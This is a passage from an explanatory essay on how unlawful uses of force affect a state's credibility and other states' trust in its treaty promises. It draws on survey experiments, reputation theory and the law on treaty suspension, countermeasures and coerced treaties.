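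Participants put the chance that A would stand firm at 80% if it had stood firm before and 35% if it had backed down, a difference of 45 percentage points. When the leader had complete control of foreign policy, A's record made a difference of 51 points if that leader was still in office and 28 points if someone else had taken over, so more than half the effect remained after a change of leader. The part that depended on the leader was 24 points for powerful leaders and 16 points for those with very little control.

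The second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed scenario of a confrontation between the United States and Iran, adapted from a war game at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Participants could now draw on what they already believed about Iran, which should have weakened the influence of its record in the story. The record still moved their estimates by 34 points, from 32% to 66%. The part of this effect that depended on the leader was smaller than in the first experiment, at 11 points for an influential leader and 5 points for a weak one.

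Renshon and colleagues concluded that people attach a reputation to whoever they think makes the decisions. They expected this to hold for other kinds of reputation too, and they expected leaders in democracies to get more of the blame or credit in national security than in monetary policy, because they have more discretion there. If trust in promises works the same way, an attack that a president orders alone should mostly damage that president's credibility, while one that the legislature approves with support from both parties should do longer-lasting damage to the country's credibility. A successor would inherit some of the damage in either case.

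The figures are harder to generalize. The participants were members of the public predicting whether a country would back down, with few other clues in the story. Renshon and colleagues were more confident that the effects exist than that they are this large.

Brewster concludes that when other states blame a country's institutions or voters, its government has little reason to hold back for the sake of the country's reputation, because no single government can easily repair the damage. Such a reputation may help others predict what the state will do without influencing what it does.

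### Allies and rivals

Observers also differ in how they explain the same act. In his 1996 book *Reputation and international politics*, the political scientist Jonathan Mercer used social psychology to study when a state acquires a reputation. As Blandford summarizes his argument, a reputation is a judgment about character, so it forms only when observers explain an act by the actor's character and not by its circumstances. People tend to attribute acts they dislike to character and acts they welcome to circumstances.

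Mercer illustrated this with President Reagan's explanations for the shooting down of two airliners. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean passenger jet in 1983, Reagan called it "an act of barbarism" and attributed it to the nature of Soviet society. He attributed the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 to the situation. Both explanations fitted what he already believed about the two militaries.

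On this theory, a rival will see an attack as proof of the attacker's aggressive character, while a government that wanted the target hit will see it as a reasonable response to a danger. Whether the observer welcomed the attack matters more than whether it is an ally, so an ally that opposed a war could judge the attacker as harshly as a rival would. Blandford applies the same reasoning to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, which many Western governments considered desirable and Russia saw as a threat.

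Rivals do not necessarily lose the most trust in the attacker. They may already have expected the worst, and in Guzman's model an expected breach changes little. The table shows how the same attack affects three observers who start with different opinions of the attacker. As before, all three think a reliable state would have attacked with probability 0.2 and an unreliable one with probability 0.6.

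| Observer | Belief that the state is reliable, before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close partner | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Undecided third state | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Rival | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The undecided state loses the most trust in the attacker. The partner has too much evidence of the attacker's good faith for one attack to outweigh, and the rival had less trust to lose. If the partner also accepts that the attack was unavoidable, as Mercer's theory suggests a government that welcomed it would, its trust does not fall at all. A researcher who measured trust only among the target's closest friends or the attacker's closest allies could therefore miss most of the loss.

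Mercer's evidence is about resolve. He tested his theory on a series of crises before the First World War, and later evidence goes against part of it. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Mercer held that rivals would not see a state as weak for backing down, because they would attribute the retreat to circumstances. Their statistical study found that states that had backed down did face more challenges later. But Mercer also held that firm, unwelcome behavior gives a state a reputation that follows it into later disputes, and the study found that both good and bad reputations for resolve had effects. His prediction about attacks is therefore better supported than his prediction about retreats.

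### Whether legal excuses work

An attacker's legal case gives other governments a reason to think the attacker broke no promise. An observer might hear the case and see an even chance that the attack was lawful self-defense. If it was lawful, a reliable state would have been just as likely as an unreliable one to launch it, so the observer's belief that the attacker is reliable should stay at 0.70. If it was unlawful, that belief should fall to 0.44. The average is 0.57, so a legal case that leaves observers unsure can still halve the attacker's loss of credibility.

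In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested how well such arguments work. In September 2024, they had about 2,800 Americans read a scenario set five years in the future, in which a foreign country's troops may have invaded a neighbor, with hundreds of casualties and dozens of civilian deaths. The scenario varied in whether the country was a democracy and whether it had a history of following or breaking international law. Participants also read about a government accused of imprisoning its opponents.

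The accused government either declined to comment, denied involvement and blamed separatists, argued that the old limits on force were obsolete, or admitted the attack but said that emergency action was justified against countries that harbor terrorists. Morse and Pratt then asked participants how certain they were that the government was responsible, how bad they thought its behavior was, and whether they would support each of four responses: a public condemnation, economic penalties, an effort to expel it from the UN Human Rights Council, and material support for the victims.

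Across the invasion and imprisonment stories, denial lowered support for punishment by 0.16 on the researchers' index, or a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with declining to comment. It worked by making people less certain of what had happened. Pleading special circumstances lowered support by 0.28, and left people just as certain that the government had done it but less outraged. Calling the rules obsolete had no clear effect on support for punishment.

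The one-sentence plea of special circumstances had an effect about 50% larger than the effect of the country's record of keeping or breaking international law. It is hard to square theories of reputation with a justification having more effect than a history of aggression. However, that history was only one line in a short story, and participants had no reason to expect further dealings with the country.

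Some participants then read a reply from a panel of UN experts. A reply that cited physical evidence and eyewitnesses completely canceled the effect of a denial. But when the government had argued that terrorism justified the attack, a reply that rejected this argument and called the attack a flagrant violation canceled only part of the argument's effect. Support for punishment stayed lower than for a government that had said nothing. An attacker that cannot hide a raid therefore has good reason to argue that the rule did not apply, even if international bodies will contradict it.

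Diplomats and defense officials reacted in much the same way. Morse and Pratt contacted about 22,000 of them on LinkedIn and got usable answers from 285, of whom 56% worked for the United States. Among officials from richer countries such as the United States, Canada and Britain, the plea of special circumstances lowered support for punishment by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. Among officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria, the plea had no significant effect, but denials did. The sample was too small to establish that the two groups really differ. If they do, a self-defense letter that satisfies officials in richer countries may do little for an attacker's standing elsewhere.

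All of these results are about punishment, which can change independently of trust. Someone who accepts that a country faced terrorists may want to spare it sanctions and still expect it to attack again when it next feels threatened. The effects on punishment and trust should differ most when a government calls the rules on force obsolete. Morse and Pratt found no clear effect of this argument on the wish to punish. But a government that makes it is announcing that it no longer considers itself bound by the rules, so other governments have good reason to stop relying on its promise to follow them. A government that pleads self-defense at least accepts the rules, which gives others some reason to think it will follow them in ordinary times.

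### More feared and less trusted

A government may attack partly to be taken seriously, and there is evidence that being seen to stand firm helps a state avoid later disputes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a strong relationship between how a state behaved in past disputes and how likely it was to face a new one. The relationship held for states that had only watched the earlier dispute, and it persisted after changes of leader. The evidence suggested that it was weaker when the earlier and later disputes concerned different kinds of issue.

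One example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain would not fight for the islands because it always made a deal over its colonies in the end. He based this on Britain's conduct since the Suez crisis of 1956 and its recent abandonment of white settlers in Rhodesia. Argentine officials discussed this history while deciding whether to invade. Once the crisis had begun, they simply repeated that Britain did not care enough about the islands.

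Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that historians often fail to find reputation in the records of a crisis because, by then, the other side's past conduct has already shaped officials' general view of what it wants. An attack could affect trust in the same way. A negotiator who demands stricter inspections may say only that the other government is dangerous, without mentioning the attack that created this impression.

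A reputation for resolve makes a state's threats more believable. But a state that demands that a rival give up a weapon is also promising not to attack if the rival complies. An unlawful attack may make the threat more believable and the promise less so, because it shows that the state is willing to use force even after promising not to. The rival may then conclude that it will be attacked whether or not it gives up the weapon, and so prefer to keep it.

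Iraq in 2003 shows that convincing an opponent of one's resolve may not be enough to make a threat work. A reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the online magazine War on the Rocks, drawing on the book *Cheap Threats*, argues that Saddam Hussein considered how the United States had behaved in past conflicts, believed it would attack, and resisted anyway. This would make sense if he had no assurance that conceding would keep him in power, since he would then have gained nothing by it. But other explanations are possible, and this case alone is not enough to choose between them.

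Some older statistical work fits the same pattern. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that Paul Huth and co-authors often found that states that had bullied an opponent in one crisis did worse in the next, as did states that had given in. If only resolve mattered, bullying should have made later threats more effective. The finding makes more sense if the opponent had also learned that concessions would not satisfy the bully.

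An unlawful attack may not even strengthen the attacker's reputation for resolve. *Dovish Reputation Theory*, which draws on experiments with the public and British members of Parliament, statistics, and historical cases, argues that fighting can leave a country tired of war and lead foreign governments to expect less resolve from it next time. A quick raid might make an attacker more feared, but if it leads to a long and unpopular war, the attacker's threats could lose credibility along with its promises.

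### The attacker as a security threat

Blandford argues that after an unlawful attack, other governments conclude that the attacker may endanger them. They respond by forming alliances against it, arming themselves, and refusing the informal help that states usually give each other, such as votes at the UN, the use of bases, or permission to fly over their territory. In Blandford's view, these responses harm the attacker more than lost treaties and worse terms do.

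He combines two ideas to explain why illegality matters here. One comes from the political scientist Stephen Walt, who argued that states form alliances against the most threatening state, not simply the most powerful one. Walt measured threat by a state's total resources, its distance, its ability to attack, and its intentions. Other states can observe the first three fairly well but have to guess at intentions. A state signals restraint when it signs a treaty limiting the use of force, and it withdraws that signal if it breaks the treaty.

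The other idea is the focal point, which the economist Thomas Schelling described as a clue that lets people coordinate without a central authority. Drivers stop at a red light even when no police officer is watching, because each expects the others to follow the signal. Governments have a similar problem when they must decide which of many possible dangers to respond to together. A breach of a rule they all agreed to gives them an obvious place to start.

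Blandford uses the years before the First World War to show the problems that arise without such a rule. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe tried to work out whether Germany wanted to dominate Europe or merely to expand its trade. He wanted Britain to support peaceful growth and oppose anything beyond "legitimate protection of existing rights". But no agreed rule marked where legitimate protection ended, so the line was too vague to restrain Germany or reassure its neighbors.

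When Russia invaded the Georgian region of South Ossetia in August 2008, American leaders could point to a breach of a basic rule. The region had only about 70,000 people, yet the invasion led Western governments to reconsider their view of Russia far more than gradual changes in its economy or military budget had.

An attack alarms other governments whether or not it is legal, which is a difficulty for this argument. Georgia's neighbors could tell that Russia was dangerous from the tanks crossing the border, regardless of whether the invasion was lawful. Blandford accepts that even a lawful American invasion of Iraq would have shown some states that the United States was able and willing to invade a Middle Eastern country. He maintains that illegality adds to the alarm, but his historical cases cannot show how much, because every attack in them was also illegal. An experiment could separate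 the two effects by describing the same attack with and without the Security Council's approval.

The Iraq war is also a hard case for Blandford because many lawyers considered the 2003 invasion illegal, yet no alliance formed against the United States. He suggests that none formed because the legal questions were complicated, America is far away, its allies depended on it for their defense, and no rival power was strong enough for them to join. He adds that some governments resisted in smaller ways. Turkey and Saudi Arabia, for instance, denied American forces bases or transport rights, and others coordinated their diplomacy against US policy. All this is plausible, but he offers the explanations after the fact, so Brewster's objection to Guzman's theory applies to them too.

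Fear of the attacker can also make other states less or more willing to sign later agreements. A third state may refuse to share sensitive technology with an attacker, even if it fully expects the attacker to comply with the terms, because the technology would make the attacker stronger. On the other hand, Blandford concedes that small countries on the edge of Europe might respond to the invasion of Georgia by moving closer to Russia, since they could not hope to resist it. A neighbor that then signs a gas or fishing agreement with Moscow may have lost trust in Russian promises but think that refusing is more dangerous than being cheated.

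## Punishment, linkage and treaty law after a breach

Governments may refuse agreements with an attacker to punish it as well as out of distrust, so Downs and Jones kept retaliation separate from reputation. One of their examples was the sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement with the UN on weapons inspections. The governments that imposed them wanted to change Iraq's behavior and were not worried that it would cheat them on trade. Governments had also used sanctions to try to change South Africa's behavior in the last years of apartheid, when no treaty was at issue.

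### Where a government pulls back

Downs and Jones suggested telling the motives apart by looking at which agreements a government cuts back. A government that distrusts the violator will pull back where another broken promise would hurt it most, while one that is punishing the violator will pull back where the violator has most to lose. The United States, for example, periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over its human rights record. It did not threaten at the same time to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other states threatened nothing. This looks like pressure, since a government that distrusted China would have had more to fear from cheating on arms.

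Suppose, with invented figures, that a third state has three agreements with an attacker.

| Agreement | Third state's loss if the attacker cheats | Attacker's loss if the third state suspends |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing sensitive technology | 50 | 10 |
| Importing the attacker's beef | 5 | 40 |
| Limiting both sides' missiles | 90 | 90 |

If a third state stops sharing technology with the attacker but keeps buying its beef, it is probably acting out of distrust, whereas if it bans the beef but keeps sharing technology, it is probably punishing the attacker. This test can't distinguish the two motives if the third state suspends the missile agreement, because both sides have a great deal at stake.

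Europe's response to the 1982 Falklands invasion is a real case like the beef ban. At Britain's request, the members of the European Community temporarily banned all imports from Argentina. The ban also suspended Argentina's rights under two agreements, one on textiles and the other on mutton and lamb, according to the UN International Law Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures*. As buyers, the Europeans had little to fear if Argentina broke the mutton and lamb agreement, while Argentina lost a large market. The test therefore points to punishment. The governments may also have come to distrust Argentina, but the ban is not evidence that they did.

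An arms treaty is harder to judge, so it helps to look at its parts separately. Suppose two rivals have agreed to cap their missiles and inspect each other's bases, and one then bombs a third country. If the other stops dismantling its own missiles and asks for more inspections, it probably doubts that the attacker will respect the cap. If it ends inspections on both sides, it gives up the protection a distrustful government should want most, which suggests anger or pressure. But it may also fear that inspectors will help the attacker choose its next targets. The motives are similarly debatable for SALT II and START II, two nuclear treaties that stalled after uses of force.

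The test also does not account for a general worsening of relations, which the political scientist Averell Schmidt has tried to measure separately. Officials furious with the attacker may cancel whatever meeting comes next, regardless of which side loses more.

A lack of punishment does not show that trust has survived either, since each state would rather leave retaliation to others. In Thompson's model of this "sanctioners' dilemma", a state weighs the harm it would suffer by letting the breach pass against the burden of imposing sanctions, plus the political backlash if other governments see its sanctions as a selfish use of power. Say the harm is 8, the burden is 5 and the backlash is 4. The state will act if it expects support, because 8 is more than 5, but not if it expects opposition, because the burden and backlash then total 9. Other states may support it only because it could otherwise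 cut their trade or aid. Whether a country joins sanctions therefore does not show whether it still trusts the attacker.

### What an injured state may suspend

Governments must also consider which existing agreements they may lawfully stop honoring. The main rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 60, if one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to its purpose.

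When one party breaches a treaty that has many parties, the others can end or suspend it by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator without the others' agreement. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as serious cheating on a disarmament treaty might.

Under Article 60, a breach of one treaty is a ground for suspending only that treaty. A state that bombs another state's laboratory violates the UN Charter, but a fishing treaty between the two remains in force. Breaking off diplomatic relations does not suspend the fishing treaty either, unless the treaty cannot work without them. The attacker cannot get out of its treaties by invoking a fundamental change of circumstances that its own breach caused.

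The rules on countermeasures, by contrast, allow linkage. The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set them out in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts and tribunals have relied on them. An injured state may temporarily stop performing obligations it owes the wrongdoer, including those on a different subject, to make the wrongdoer end its unlawful conduct and repair the damage. After the raid, the target could close its waters to the attacker's boats even though the fishing treaty promised them access.

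The commission attached several limits:

- The injured state must first demand that the wrongdoer meet its obligations, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- Its response must be in proportion to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or ignore the immunity of diplomats.
- It must stop as soon as the wrongdoer has complied.

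The International Court of Justice applied the rule on proportion to a dispute over dams on the Danube. It found that Hungary had breached its treaty with Czechoslovakia, but that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was a disproportionate response. A state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk, because if it has misjudged the law, it breaks the law itself. This risk is serious when the attacker has a plausible claim of self-defense.

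States can also agree in advance to keep a treaty out of such disputes. Members of the World Trade Organization, for instance, must get its authorization before they retaliate over a breach of its rules. Negotiators who wanted a fishing treaty to stay in force through a war could include a clause against suspending it.

The commission's commentary describes countermeasures as a form of "inducement, not punishment". United Nations records of the commission's debates include the objection that governments may use them to punish, for political or economic reasons. Still, the procedure provides useful evidence of motive, because a government that sends a formal demand and names the conduct that would end its measures is applying pressure, whether or not it thinks the attacker is honest.

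Distrust is harder to detect in the legal record. The Vienna Convention does not list fear of future cheating by another party as a ground for suspending a treaty. A government with that fear has to use the treaty's exit clause, if there is one, or find another legal argument, and it may well describe its withdrawal as a response to the attack. It can act on its distrust more openly by declining to sign new treaties, since no rule obliges a state to make one. International lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act of this kind "retorsion".

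### Third states

The ban on aggression protects the international community as a whole, so under the commission's articles any state, even one the attacker did not harm, may demand that the attacker stop, guarantee that it will not attack again, and compensate the victim. The law is unsettled on whether a state that was not harmed may also take countermeasures. The commission found that practice was sparse and came from few states. It saw no clearly recognized right to take such measures and left the matter to later development of the law. Some years later, the legal scholar Schack still called the legality of collective countermeasures a fraught question.

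Governments have often acted despite the doubt. During the Kosovo crisis of 1998, European countries banned Yugoslav flights, although for several countries this meant breaking aviation agreements. Britain at first intended to give the twelve months' notice that its agreement required. It then stopped the flights at once, arguing that Slobodan Milosevic's government had forfeited the right to insist on notice because of his human rights record. Yugoslavia protested that the ban was unlawful. In 1982, the Netherlands suspended aid that it owed Suriname by treaty after the military government there cracked down on its opponents. The Dutch pleaded a fundamental change of circumstances rather than a right to take countermeasures.

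This uncertainty affects what researchers can learn from suspended treaties. A cautious third state may keep honoring an old fishing agreement with an attacker it no longer trusts, only because it has no clear right to stop. Its distrust is more likely to show in the new agreements it refuses or the extra guarantees it demands before signing.

### Treaties signed under the threat of force

A treaty that the attacker and the target make after the attack is void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention if it was "procured" by the threat or use of force in violation of the Charter's principles.

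For centuries, the law upheld peace treaties even when a state had signed out of fear. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, cites the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who thought such treaties had to be binding because otherwise nobody could rely on an enemy's promises, and each side would have to fight until it had destroyed the other. The law began to change when states renounced war in the Paris pact of 1928. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League of Nations declared that its members must not recognize treaties brought about by such means.

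A void treaty has no legal force from the start. This is harsher than Article 60, which lets the injured party choose to keep the treaty. The parties cannot save a void treaty's acceptable clauses, and the target cannot make it valid by going along with it for a few years, though the two states can make a new agreement once the coercion has ended.

In *Bombs for Bargains*, Najandimanesh (2026), a law professor in Tehran, applied Article 52 to a possible treaty between the United States and Iran after that year's war. Najandimanesh argued that such a treaty would be void only if force had a "decisive influence" on a state's consent, though force need not be the state's only reason for signing. A peace treaty is valid if the winner fought in lawful self-defense, even if the loser signed from weakness. It is probably void if an unlawful attacker threatens more strikes until its victim accepts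 particular terms. Donald Trump reportedly said that the United States would bomb Iran the next day if it refused a deal, and Najandimanesh treats such remarks as possible evidence of coercion.

Even so, proving that a particular deal was void would be hard. The United States says that it acted in self-defense, and if it did so lawfully, Article 52 does not apply. Iran could also have had other reasons to sign. It had accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, and it was negotiating when the strikes of June 2025 began. It wanted relief from sanctions too, and economic pressure does not count as force under Article 52, because the convention's drafters rejected proposals to include it. The two governments might also never get a binding ruling, because the convention's procedure for a dispute about Article 52 leads only to conciliation unless both sides agree to go further.

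Article 52 therefore creates a credibility problem for the attacker too, because a later government in the target state may have a respectable legal argument for ignoring any promise the attacker extracted. Rasmussen suggests that a peace agreement is more likely to be lawful if a lasting ceasefire or the Security Council's approval comes first. In June 2026 the United States and Iran agreed in a memorandum to seek a binding UN resolution endorsing their final deal, according to Chatham House's *The US–Iran memorandum of understanding nods to international law* (2026). Such a resolution might give the terms a legal basis that did not depend on Iran's consent alone. But the United States could veto any version it disliked, so the Council's approval would be weak evidence that Iran had agreed freely.

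Article 52 would not void a fishing treaty that the two states negotiate years later, unless threats of force secured that treaty as well. The agreement most at risk is a promise by the target not to rebuild what the bombs destroyed, which is probably the agreement the attacker wants most.

### Ending punishment and restoring trust

An attacker that wants to resume cooperation needs to know why its partners withdrew. If they were punishing it, they can stop as soon as the two sides reach a bargain. Downs and Jones give the example of oil producers who respond to one member's overproduction by abandoning their agreement to limit output. After a while, the violator can point out that it has lost more than it gained by cheating and that unrestricted production is hurting everyone. The others then have good reason to restore the agreement, even if they swore never to do so.

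That bargain does not require the others to change their opinion of the violator, and an attacker cannot regain trust in the same way. If it withdraws its troops and pays full compensation, its victim must end any countermeasures, but a third state that doubts its word can still refuse a new treaty. The attacker can also guarantee that it will not attack again, as the law may require. But because its promises are already in doubt, the guarantee will persuade few people unless others can check that it is kept or impose heavy penalties for a breach.

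Partners can gather the evidence they need by starting with small agreements. Downs and Jones expected governments to test new states this way before risking a lot on them, and governments could do the same with a former attacker. They might sign a one-year fishing agreement with shared catch records before considering a ten-year one. They could also demand inspections, or stage the exchange so that neither side gives up much before the other has done its part.

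How quickly cooperation recovers is a clue to why it broke down. If the attacker's partners resume trade on the old terms as soon as it pays compensation, they were probably punishing it. If they return slowly and ask for inspections they never wanted before, they had probably stopped trusting it.

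## Survey experiments on whether distrust spreads between subjects

Governments rarely explain why they turned down an agreement, so their refusals are only indirect evidence of what they believe. In a survey experiment, researchers can ask people directly whether they expect a state to keep a promise. They randomly choose which participants read about a broken promise, so a clear difference between the groups' answers very probably comes from the breach.

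To test the opening case fully, researchers would vary whether a raid was lawful and then ask participants how much they would trust the attacker to keep agreements on fishing, tariffs and missiles. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment as of 2026. In the closest studies, the misconduct is the mistreatment of prisoners, a military buildup, pressure on a neighbor or an unspecified broken promise.

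### From prisoners of war to tariffs

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) tests whether distrust over a breached security treaty extends to a possible trade agreement. The researcher surveyed 1,098 Americans in October 2016 and 1,000 South Koreans the following month. The Americans came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and were somewhat more liberal than the country overall. The South Korean sample matched the population on gender, age, education and political views.

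Participants read that South Korea had promised the United States, in a security treaty, not to mistreat prisoners of war for military advantage. Some then read that independent monitors had found South Korea violating the treaty in its handling of captured North Korean special forces. Others read that the monitors had found it complying faithfully. In both versions, the two governments were considering a new treaty that would forbid South Korea from destroying historical artifacts and monuments in war. American participants estimated how likely South Korea was to keep the new treaty, and South Korean participants estimated how likely Americans were to believe that it would.

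Compared with reading about compliance, reading about the breach lowered Americans' belief that South Korea would comply by 23.3 percentage points, and lowered South Koreans' estimates of American belief by 12.6 points. The researcher warned against comparing the two figures, since translation alone might explain the difference. Each is still good evidence that distrust can spread from one rule about war to another. The mistreated prisoners were North Koreans, so Americans had little reason to want revenge, and the question was about what South Korea would do, not what it deserved. However, no group read a version without any record, so part of the 23.3 points may be trust that South Korea gained by complying.

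In the second part of the experiment, all participants read about the breach, and the researcher varied whether the new treaty concerned prisoners again, artifacts, or tariffs on certain American exports. The tariff version stated that the agreement had nothing to do with prisoners or war.

| New treaty after the same breach | Americans' belief that South Korea would comply | South Koreans' estimate of American belief |
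|---|---|---|
| Artifacts instead of prisoners | 4.7 points higher | 5.9 points higher |
| Tariffs instead of artifacts | 10.0 points higher | No significant difference (1.7 points) |

Americans trusted South Korea more when the new treaty's subject was less related to that of the treaty it had broken. South Koreans expected Americans to be a little more trusting about artifacts than about prisoners, but no more trusting about tariffs than about artifacts.

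These results fit Guzman's picture of ripples that weaken with distance, but they do not show how much the breach damaged trust in the tariff treaty, because the researcher compared a breach with compliance only for the artifact treaty. Suppose, with invented levels, that after the breach Americans saw a 50% chance that South Korea would keep the artifact treaty and a 60% chance that it would keep the tariff treaty. After compliance, they would have put the artifact treaty at about 73%. The published differences would allow the tariff treaty's figure after compliance to be 60%, which would mean the breach did no harm to trust on trade, or 83%, which would mean it did as much harm there as on artifacts.

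The researcher recognized this problem and asked participants to explain their answers, then used a statistical model to sort the explanations into common themes. Americans tended to write that the subjects were separate rather than that tariffs are easier to comply with. One wrote that the treatment of North Korean prisoners "is unrelated" to the new deal. Some explanations mentioned different expectations for different subjects. On balance, the explanations make it more likely that distrust really weakened as the subjects became less related, but they don't show how much of it carried over to trade.

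### Why the violator's own public expected more distrust

When asked to explain their answers, South Koreans often wrote that the earlier violation would matter just as much whatever the new subject was. "We already lost their trust," one participant wrote. The study offers several possible reasons why South Koreans expected distrust to spread further than Americans seemed to.

The political scientist Shiping Tang described a "cult of reputation" among leaders, who he argued worry constantly that other states will judge them by their past conduct, yet do not judge other states that way. The same may be true of ordinary citizens. A breach by their own country is embarrassing and easier to remember than a breach by one of many foreign partners, which is minor news.

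The alliance between the two countries may also have mattered. The American version called South Korea "our ally", and Mercer's theory suggests that people look for excuses when a friendly state misbehaves. Americans could have blamed the pressure of dealing with North Korean infiltrators, which would have given them no reason to expect South Korea to cheat on tariffs. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defense, while the United States has many such allies. South Koreans therefore had much more to fear from a loss of American trust, which may have led them to expect the worst.

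The timing could have added to that fear. The American survey ended before the November 8, 2016 presidential election, and the South Korean one began eight days after it. Donald Trump, who won, had complained during the campaign that the United States got "practically nothing" for protecting South Korea. South Koreans who had just heard this might well have expected Americans to be unforgiving about everything.

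Another possibility is that South Koreans see promises on different subjects as more closely connected than Americans do. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it did not ask South Koreans how they would judge another country, or Americans how they thought others judged the United States. The researcher thought such a difference unlikely and proposed asking people in the same country both questions.

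If the gap is real and common, voters who overestimate how far distrust will spread may press their government to keep its agreements, restraining it more than its partners' actual reactions would justify. A government might then hesitate to launch a raid for fear of losing trade deals that were never in danger. But the South Koreans were not necessarily wrong, because no group read about compliance and then about tariffs, so nobody knows how much trust on trade Americans had withdrawn.

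### Broken commitments to peace

Blandford's historical cases could not separate the effect of a broken promise from that of the violence. Takei (2025) dealt with a similar problem in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* by keeping the conduct the same and varying only whether it broke a promise.

In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read a story set in the 2030s about tensions between China and Japan over Taiwan and a group of disputed islands. In it, one of the two countries announced a massive military buildup. Some participants also read that the buildup departed from an earlier commitment, either China's promise of a "peaceful rise" or Japan's policy of military restraint since the Second World War. Everyone then rated from 1 to 4 how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

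Learning of the earlier commitment cut belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points. The share of participants who said they were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. Belief in Japan's commitments fell less, from 3.07 to 2.91. The share likely to believe Japan fell by 5 percentage points, just short of statistical significance. The difference between the two countries was statistically significant.

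The broken promise therefore did damage beyond any alarm about the weapons. This supports Blandford's view that a breach adds to the threat other states see, although the promises here were loose statements of policy, not treaty obligations. One plausible explanation for Japan's smaller loss is that Americans welcomed a stronger ally and excused its change of policy, as Mercer's theory predicts. Another is that they already trusted Japan so much that one disappointment hardly changed their view.

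The question was about commitments in general, so the answers cannot show whether Americans would doubt a Chinese promise on fishing as much as one on missiles. Most participants had just read about islands, Taiwan and rearmament, so they may well have been thinking of security promises.

Takei found much weaker effects with other questions. Participants used five-point scales to rate their support for the country's new policy, their willingness to work with its government, and their trust in its government and its citizens. Only three of the eight results, four for each country, were statistically significant. Trust in the government fell for both countries and support for the new policy fell for Japan, but willingness to work with the government did not fall significantly for either. The loss was not larger for China than for Japan on any of these questions, so the finding that rivals lose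 more is based on a single measure.

People can sensibly doubt a government's word and still want to work with it. Even a large fall in trust barely changes the odds that a state will honor an easy treaty, as in the earlier fishing example. Cooperation may also be worth the risk when both sides need it. But each version of the story had only about 380 readers, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in willingness to cooperate.

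### China's record with Vietnam

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which China made its demand of the United States, whereas Americans were bystanders in Takei's scenario. In March 2018, 1,028 Americans read about an imagined crisis in 2025 over islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus and China claims as the Diaoyu. China demanded that the United States recognize its sovereignty over the islands, threatened to act if it refused, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations.

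Participants also learned that in 2020 China and Vietnam had agreed to divide another disputed island chain, the Paracels. Some read that China had respected the deal since then, while others read that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions. The researchers separately varied whether China or the United States was the stronger military power in the region.

Participants who read that China had respected the deal trusted its assurance that it would leave American forces alone if the United States gave way more, by about 0.35 points on a five-point scale. They were also about 13% less willing to resist the demand. China's record with Vietnam had no clear effect on whether participants believed its threat, so restraint did not make China look weak in this scenario. Greater military power made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable.

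This is direct evidence that mistreating one partner can lower trust among others. The Americans had lost nothing in the Paracels, yet they used China's conduct there to judge its promises to them. The result goes against the strict view that states have a separate reputation with each partner. It has less bearing on fishing or trade, because both disputes were about islands. Cebul and colleagues suggested that how far people believe assurances might depend on how similar the present dispute is to possible future ones, but they did not test this.

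Takei also pointed out that China behaved more aggressively in the version where it went back on the deal, so participants may have reacted to the aggression rather than the broken agreement. An unlawful attack combines the two in the same way. Which of them caused the doubt may matter little to a government deciding whether to believe an attacker's next assurance. The cause matters more for a fishing treaty, because a state can be aggressive about territory and still respect catch limits.

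### Military promises and support for a trade deal

*How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US-China trade* (Schweinberger, 2022) provides direct evidence on trade. In November 2020, 4,181 people in the United States and China took part in its two experiments, which dealt with promise breaking in general and did not mention illegal force.

The first concerned only trade. Participants considered a trade agreement with a country that had kept its past trade promises, had broken them, or had no stated record. Broken promises reduced support by more than kept promises raised it. When Americans had no information about the partner's record, they preferred an ally to China. After they read about broken promises, their support no longer differed significantly between an ally, an unnamed adversary and China. This is hard to reconcile with Takei's finding that a rival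 loses more. One possible reason is that Americans could see Japan's rearmament as good for their own security, but they don't benefit when an ally cheats on tariffs.

In the second experiment, participants chose between two proposed trade agreements that differed in several ways, including the expected economic growth, whether the partner was an ally, and whether it had been reliable in trade, military affairs, human rights, the environment and culture. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers can estimate how much each feature matters by averaging over many choices. If a feature made no difference, proposals with it would be chosen 50% of the time.

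| Subject of the partner's past promises | Americans: chosen if kept | Americans: chosen if broken | Chinese: chosen if kept | Chinese: chosen if broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 58% | 44% | 63% | 38% |
| Military affairs | 55% | 45% | 56% | 45% |
| Human rights | 54% | 45% | 56% | 45% |

A bad record on military promises lowered a trade partner's score by about 10 points among Americans and 11 among Chinese participants. Among the Chinese participants, this effect was larger than the 4-point difference between an ally and an adversary. A partner's record on the environment and culture had no significant effect among Americans and a smaller effect than its military record among the Chinese participants.

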